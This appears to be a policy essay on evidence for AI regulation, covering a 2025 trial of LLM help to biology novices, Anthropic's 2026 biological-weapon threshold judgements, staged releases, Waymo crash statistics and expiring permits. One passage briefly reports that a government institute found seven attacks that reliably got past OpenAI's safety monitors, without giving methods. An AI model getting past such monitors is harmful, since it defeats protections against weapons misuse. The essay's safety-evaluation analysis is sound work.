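*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, worked alone at a laboratory bench on five standard tasks over 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the extra classifiers that block dangerous content, so the trial came closer than OpenAI's quiz to measuring what the models themselves could do.

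The trial's tasks used techniques that someone would need to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but nobody made a weapon. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

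| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully (regular attenders only) | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trial found no significant difference on the core tasks, or on any single task in the analysis of all participants. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks.

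Some of the other results favoured AI. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, people who used AI were more likely to reach the step. In an analysis added after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups of novices named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models had beaten experts on written tests, so these results are a clear example of the evaluation gap.

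### Why this is not evidence of no effect

The 95% confidence interval for the main ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, the trial is compatible with anywhere from about 1.6% to 17% succeeding with it. A regulator might ignore a success rate of 1.6% but would certainly care about one of 17%.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, while subject experts and superforecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, but here they overestimated how much AI would help. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

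The result is still some evidence against AI doubling the odds of success. Successes of four and five would be about 0.42 times as likely if AI doubled the odds as if it made no difference. A regulator who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now put the probability of a doubling at about 30%. A new trial would need roughly 630 people, four times as many as this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

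Even a larger trial in the summer of 2025 would have tested only the models available then. Participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just restricted, and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 became available partway through. Later models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice with them. Two in five participants in the AI group never uploaded an image, so more skilled users might have got more help from the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

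The trial also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project, so someone who passed all five tasks would still be far from having a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

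### The judgements of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was no longer unsure whether its models could help novices make known chemical or biological weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model met the CB-1 threshold, which means it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make such a weapon. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

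Three weeks later the company reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as the earlier models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

Anthropic seems to have given uncertainty less weight at the higher threshold, CB-2. In 2025 it applied stricter protections to Opus 4 because it could not establish that the model was far enough below the lower threshold. In 2026 it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and did not treat the model as having crossed it. The uncertainty may have been smaller in 2026, but outsiders can't easily check because Anthropic ran most of Mythos 5.1's evaluations itself.

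In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the results. Teams used the model in research exercises, and graders estimated that reproducing their work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

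Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what figure would have changed it. The conclusion stayed the same even though the estimate of working days nearly doubled in under two months. He expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This worry is reasonable because the case for placing these models below CB-2 rests largely on their poor judgement, and a better way of using them might correct that after release. However, Anthropic does use human experts and open-ended tasks, which are more likely to reveal a new ability than a fixed list of questions.

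Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When the company launched an earlier version in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered a safeguard on average. When that happened, a weaker model answered instead. The average covers all users and several topics, so the share was probably much higher for biologists.

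### Was the precaution justified?

The decisions of 2025 should be judged on what the companies knew at the time. Their models answered expert-level questions well, some specialists expected them to provide real help, and the few earlier studies in real laboratories had been small or short. The companies could remove the safeguards later, but they could not take back help already given to someone planning an attack.

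Breakeven analysis gives a rough idea of how much danger would justify the safeguards. Suppose they cost $50 million a year in lost work and computing, an attack would do $100 billion of damage, and the safeguards would stop half of the attacks that AI made possible. They would be worth having if the model would otherwise add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack. These figures are invented, and someone who thought such attacks were almost impossible could reasonably disagree. But in the summer of 2025 nobody had enough evidence to be confident that the added danger was below that level.

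Fortune (2025) quotes one of OpenAI's staff, who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as a model for other developers. Both seem right that OpenAI should have acted, but neither shows that the safeguards were good enough. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, argues that OpenAI's security standard was too vague for outsiders to check whether the company had met it.

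Later evidence changes the estimate of the danger, but not the quality of the original decision. If novices without AI had a 0.1% yearly chance of carrying out an attack, and success in an attack rose in proportion to success in the laboratory, AI would have to double their chances for the safeguards to be worth the cost. Hong and colleagues' best estimate is that AI multiplied novices' chances of success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, which is less than double, but their range extends to 2.62. The trial therefore weakens the case for restricting mid-2025 models but does not settle it.

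Anthropic's finding that its 2026 models can help novices supports one of the company's reasons for acting early, which was to practise using the safeguards before it was sure it needed them, though it does not show that Opus 4 could help novices. A company that waited for Hong and colleagues' results would have received them nine months after the release of Opus 4, and they covered models that were already out of date.

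### What a regulator could copy

A regulator could require stricter safeguards for a model unless its developer shows that the model is well below a capability threshold. The regulator should say beforehand which results would count as "well below", so that "cannot rule out" does not cover every model.

The companies' response is worth copying too. Both kept their products on sale, blocked a limited range of assistance and planned exceptions for vetted researchers. A public rule could also require the developer to report by a set date how many legitimate requests it blocked, and to loosen safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary.

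Public bodies can test safeguards too. OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute confidential information about its monitors, and the institute found seven attacks that reliably got past early versions of the safeguards. OpenAI fixed all seven. Governments could also pay for larger laboratory trials and repeat them with new models, since a developer has little reason to fund a study of its competitors' products.

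The informality of Anthropic's decision is harder for a regulator to copy. Anthropic can restrict its own model on a suspicion, withhold the details of the threat and change its mind the next month. A regulator that restricts someone else's model has to work within its legal powers and give reasons a court would accept. It may also be unable to publish its best evidence, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. Judges or independent reviewers with security clearance could examine that evidence, but this would take longer than a company's internal decision.

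A regulator should not copy the arrangement in which one organisation sets the threshold, runs most of the tests, judges the result and can revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. The following month, the company judged Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2. The update may have been justified, since thresholds often need correcting once people start using them. A regulator could allow for such corrections by requiring the developer to report the next model's results against both the old and new thresholds.

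A company's precaution also covers only its own models. If Anthropic blocks a request and a competitor's equally capable model answers it, the public faces nearly the same danger and Anthropic's users are worse off. A regulator can apply one threshold to every developer in its jurisdiction, which no company can do.

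## Can limited release supply the missing evidence?

Tests and trials leave out much of what the public will do with a system, so a regulator may have to let some people use it and count what goes wrong. In a staged release, the system gets more users or more powers only if the evidence from the last step was good enough. Launching in one city first counts as a staged release only if someone has decided beforehand what would make the company stop.

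For the medicines chatbot, the regulator could put the terms of the first stage in a short permit.

| Term | First stage |
|---|---|
| Users | Adult patients at 20 clinics |
| Tasks | Questions about medicines the patient already takes |
| Powers | Answering questions, but not ordering medicines or changing prescriptions |
| Events to count | Answers that pharmacists judge dangerous, in a random sample of 10,000 |
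| Result that permits expansion | Four or fewer |
| Result that forces retreat | 16 or more, or any death or lasting injury from an answer |
| Expiry | Six months after the start |

The numbers are based on the assumption that the regulator will accept one dangerous answer in 1,000, or about ten in the sample. If the true rate were at or above that level, the pharmacists would find four or fewer dangerous answers at most 3% of the time. If it were at or below that level, they would find 16 or more less than 5% of the time. With any result in between, the chatbot's release stays at its current stage. Under these rules, a product only somewhat better than the standard would often fail to qualify for expansion. A chatbot with half the accepted rate would qualify 44% of the time, and one with a fifth of it 95% of the time. A company could improve its chances by paying for a larger sample.

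The regulator should choose the events before the stage begins, because people can interpret the same records differently afterwards. Vadlamani and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, software used in American criminal justice to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported racial disparities in how often it wrongly predicted reoffending. The developer replied that the software was fair by another measure, because a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for each group. More data would not have settled which measure to use.

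### How many serious events could the next stage bring?

After n independent uses without a serious event, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. A release k times larger has kn uses, so the expected number of serious events could be as high as

kn × 3/n = 3k.

A first stage without a serious event is therefore compatible with about 30 such events in a next stage ten times as large, whether the first had 1,000 uses or a million. A longer first stage helps only if the next one doesn't grow in proportion. If the next stage will have 100,000 uses, a first stage of 10,000 uses without a serious event is compatible with about 30 events in the next, and one of 50,000 is compatible with about six.

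The regulator can avoid most of these events by stopping the release early, if it hears about the first one in time. Suppose the first stage had 10,000 uses and the second has 10,000 a day for ten days. At the highest rate still plausible, there would be three serious events a day. A regulator that learned of the first one immediately could stop the release after a single event. If reports took ten days to arrive, all 30 events would happen before the regulator learned of the first.

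This may be tolerable when people can correct the errors, for example if a pharmacist can put a patient back on the right dose, but not when one event would be a catastrophe. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes rules for authorising AI systems, including one for restricted releases: "An exposure percentage limits scale; it is not a restriction on the pathway." If a severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved, the permit must also name a control outside the model that stops the harm from reaching people, with evidence that it works.

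For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, limiting access to 1% of users would not meet this rule, because the one dangerous user might be among them. Before any release, the regulator would need other evidence, such as laboratory trials and attempts by experts to break the safeguards.

### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of a staged release. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. In the United States, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven by humans. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

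Even that would only put an upper limit on the death rate. To estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could gather this evidence before putting the cars on sale. They called for other testing methods and for regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

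Most of the evidence about Waymo's driverless taxis came after their release. Waymo, which operates in five American metropolitan areas, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It started with 74,000 such miles in Phoenix in 2020. Even if nobody had been hurt that year, those miles could have ruled out only injury-crash rates above about 40 per million miles, some 20 times the human rate there. The case for allowing the first stage therefore had to rest on other evidence, such as simulations and driving with a human supervisor.

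The table shows Waymo's latest figures beside those from an outside study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published as a preprint in July. The study covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
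| Waymo: serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Waymo: any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: serious enough to report to police | 64 | 203 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| Teoh and colleagues: any injury | 14 | 75 | 81% (68% to 89%) |

The intervals in Waymo's rows follow from the crash counts if the human rate is treated as exact. They allow for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. For example, the count of three serious crashes could rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports, which it can't always get in time. With three more serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

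Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to test whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Its mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure is a minimum, based on the national death rate and assuming no deaths. Fewer serious injuries are encouraging, since the same improvements should also prevent deaths. However, a record of separate crashes is little help in predicting an event that affects the whole fleet at once, such as a cyberattack, which Kalra and Paddock list as a possible new danger.

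Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. The company explains that dividing the miles among versions would leave too few for each comparison. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a new version would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could collect that evidence within weeks, but the public would be riding in the new version during that time.

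### Safer than whom?

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same places, including drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. Teoh and colleagues do the same, but point out that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Someone could reasonably expect a machine to drive as well as a sober, attentive person. Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect its cars have on today's roads. Some of its tests before release use an attentive driver as the standard, but Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers in the same way because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

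Average driving seems the right comparison for deciding whether the taxis make the roads safer overall, provided that is what they replace. If most passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi with a careful professional driver, the benefit would be smaller. Waymo says no public data allows a comparison with such drivers. It does cite an insurance study in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than cars of all ages and 90% fewer than recent models, which have better safety equipment.

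A human crash benchmark can depend more on which streets it covers than on which drivers it includes. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area. Waymo's taxis had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers there by Waymo's comparison, and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues'. Both comparisons show a reduction, so a regulator could be fairly confident of an improvement without knowing its size.

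Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the outside study had nobody inside, which further complicates the comparison because fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars cannot explain most of the improvement, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. But if empty taxis add to traffic, they could offset some of the public benefit.

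### Many records, few answers

Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that companies had filed under a federal order. After they removed duplicates, 977 incidents remained. They then excluded incidents on private property, those with a person driving, those that were not really crashes and two without a usable description, which left 736. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported 159 of these to the police. Of those, 105 involved cars with no human driver inside. They excluded the 41 that involved Cruise cars because Cruise had not published the mileage needed to calculate a rate, which left the 64 Waymo crashes.

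The reports had some use, but they were meant to alert officials to possible defects. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that people often treat such records as if they were designed to compare safety. Their other example is California's disengagement reports, which list the times a test car stopped driving itself. A company could improve its figures by choosing easier roads, and the old reports left out testing in other states.

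Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which sets out before deployment what claim the data should support. It specifies:

- which ability the evaluator wants to judge, and which event stands in for it
- how many miles, users or tasks gave that event a chance to happen
- which places and conditions the claim covers
- who records the events, who can see the data and who chooses the comparison.

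They offer an argument without experimental evidence that such contracts improve decisions. But the driverless-car study supports their main point. No national rule requires companies to report mileage, so three researchers who read hundreds of crash descriptions could calculate a crash rate for only one company. Teoh and colleagues recommend monthly mileage reports for each location, a clear main record for each crash, the same injury scale that police use, and a ban on blacking out entire descriptions. These changes would cost little compared with the cars.

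### Sandboxes, monitoring and incident reports

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try products on a limited scale under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules waived. Financial regulators were the first to use sandboxes, and Koh and Sanguanmoo report that more than 50 jurisdictions had some form of sandbox by 2020. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI.

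The argument for an adaptive speed limit also applies to sandboxes, provided that the regulator moves the limit only when its own view of the danger changes. But that argument is a theorem about an ideal sandbox. The number of countries with a sandbox does not show that real ones catch dangerous products. An evaluation would have to test whether products that went through a sandbox later did less harm than similar products that did not. Measuring whether companies raised money or reached the market would not show this. The comparison is difficult because careful companies may be more likely to apply. A regulator could learn more by admitting qualified applicants in random order and comparing the early entrants with those still waiting.

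Incident reports are cheaper than a sandbox and can cover every user, but they count only failures, not total use. If the chatbot's company reports 12 dangerous answers in January and 24 in June, the product may look worse, but if the monthly number of answers grew from 100,000 to 400,000, the failure rate fell by half. Reports are most useful for finding kinds of harm that nobody had thought to count.

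Monitoring can supply an error rate because the company or regulator checks a sample of all uses. Someone still has to determine which answers were wrong, and Vadlamani and colleagues warn that this information may arrive late or never. They also note that a developer's staff can examine everything, while outside researchers can usually only type in questions and read the answers. Lin and colleagues accept that companies have to supply much of the evidence, and suggest checking it through outside replication and controlled access to the data. Waymo made some of this checking possible by publishing its mileage and crash lists, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method.

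### Permissions that end when the system changes

Evidence from a limited release concerns the version people used. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on, including the model, its tools, its data and the people who check it. When the developer changes a component, the effect on the evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on that component.

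| How much the evidence relies on the component | Small patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Evidence no longer counts |
| To some extent | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Hardly at all | No effect | No effect | Review |

For example, replacing the model in the medicines chatbot would invalidate the results of the dosage test. A study of how well pharmacists catch errors depends less on the model, so the company could use the old results to support its existing permission, but not an expansion, until a deadline for repeating the study. If the company had listed no dependencies, any change larger than a patch would require a retest, so the company would not benefit from leaving the list blank.

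This scheme is more practical than starting again after every update, and stricter than letting a permission cover whatever the product becomes. Srivastava has not tested it on real decisions and describes the table as illustrative. The company has a reason to call a major change minor, so the regulator needs to define each size of change or check a sample of changes. Patches can also add up. Srivastava acknowledges that the scheme does not model this and suggests a limit on cumulative change.

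### How limited release can fail

Under-reporting makes a product look safer than it is. If clinics report only one serious event in ten, the true number of events in a stage with no reports could be ten times higher than if reporting were complete, and a tenfold expansion could bring 300 serious events instead of 30. Patients may not realise that the chatbot's advice made them ill. The regulator can reduce the problem by auditing a random sample of conversations and following up with those patients, instead of waiting for complaints. It can also measure how much the auditors miss. Srivastava would credit human oversight only after testing it with planted errors at a realistic workload.

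With driverless cars, the bias is in the opposite direction. Companies have to report even minor crashes, while people fail to report about a third of crashes with injuries, so an uncorrected comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are.

Early users may also differ from later ones. Clinics that volunteer for a trial may have more staff and healthier patients. Waymo's record includes hardly any driving in snow and excludes motorways, so it provides little evidence about safety on a winter motorway. A company can address this by choosing clinics at random from those it eventually wants to serve, and by counting results for each important group separately. If only 500 of 10,000 uses concern elderly patients with kidney disease, seeing no failures rules out only failure rates above about 0.6% for them. A separate count should begin whenever the system is extended to a new group or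 place, or given a new power.

Unlike patients who sign a consent form, pedestrians near self-driving cars never agreed to take part. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Evidence about the risk to such people can also take the longest to collect. The outside study of Waymo found only three crashes with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's more recent figures are much clearer, with 9 crashes that injured cyclists against 65 expected.

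A regulator should set separate stopping rules for harm to outsiders, start the release where few of them are exposed, and require the company to compensate them. The case for exposing them is stronger when the new system replaces something that already endangers them, as driverless taxis replace human drivers, than when the danger would be entirely new.

A staged release also has to be reversible. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw them, so the rule that forces retreat has no effect. The developer could first offer the model through its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and cut off access. But a clean record there would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards. To find out, testers would have to remove the safeguards themselves before publication, on copies the developer still controls. Srivastava sorts an AI agent's actions by reversibility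 and requires human approval above a chosen level. A regulator could treat releases the same way and require the strongest evidence for irreversible ones.

Finally, temporary arrangements can become permanent. Once thousands of patients rely on the chatbot, officials may renew its permit without looking hard at the evidence. A temporary restriction may also persist because no official wants to be blamed for lifting it. Under Srivastava's rule for permissions, an expired permission counts as no permission, and renewal requires a new record and a named person who approves it. The permit should include a plan for moving patients to another service, because without one the regulator will find it almost impossible to let the permit expire.

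Restrictions need deadlines too, but what should happen at the deadline depends on the harm. If the feared errors can be corrected, the restriction should lapse unless the regulator publishes reasons for keeping it. If the danger is a catastrophe, the restriction should continue until someone has reviewed it, because otherwise a company could wait out the deadline without producing any evidence. The regulator should then have to state at each review what evidence would end the restriction and who is collecting it.
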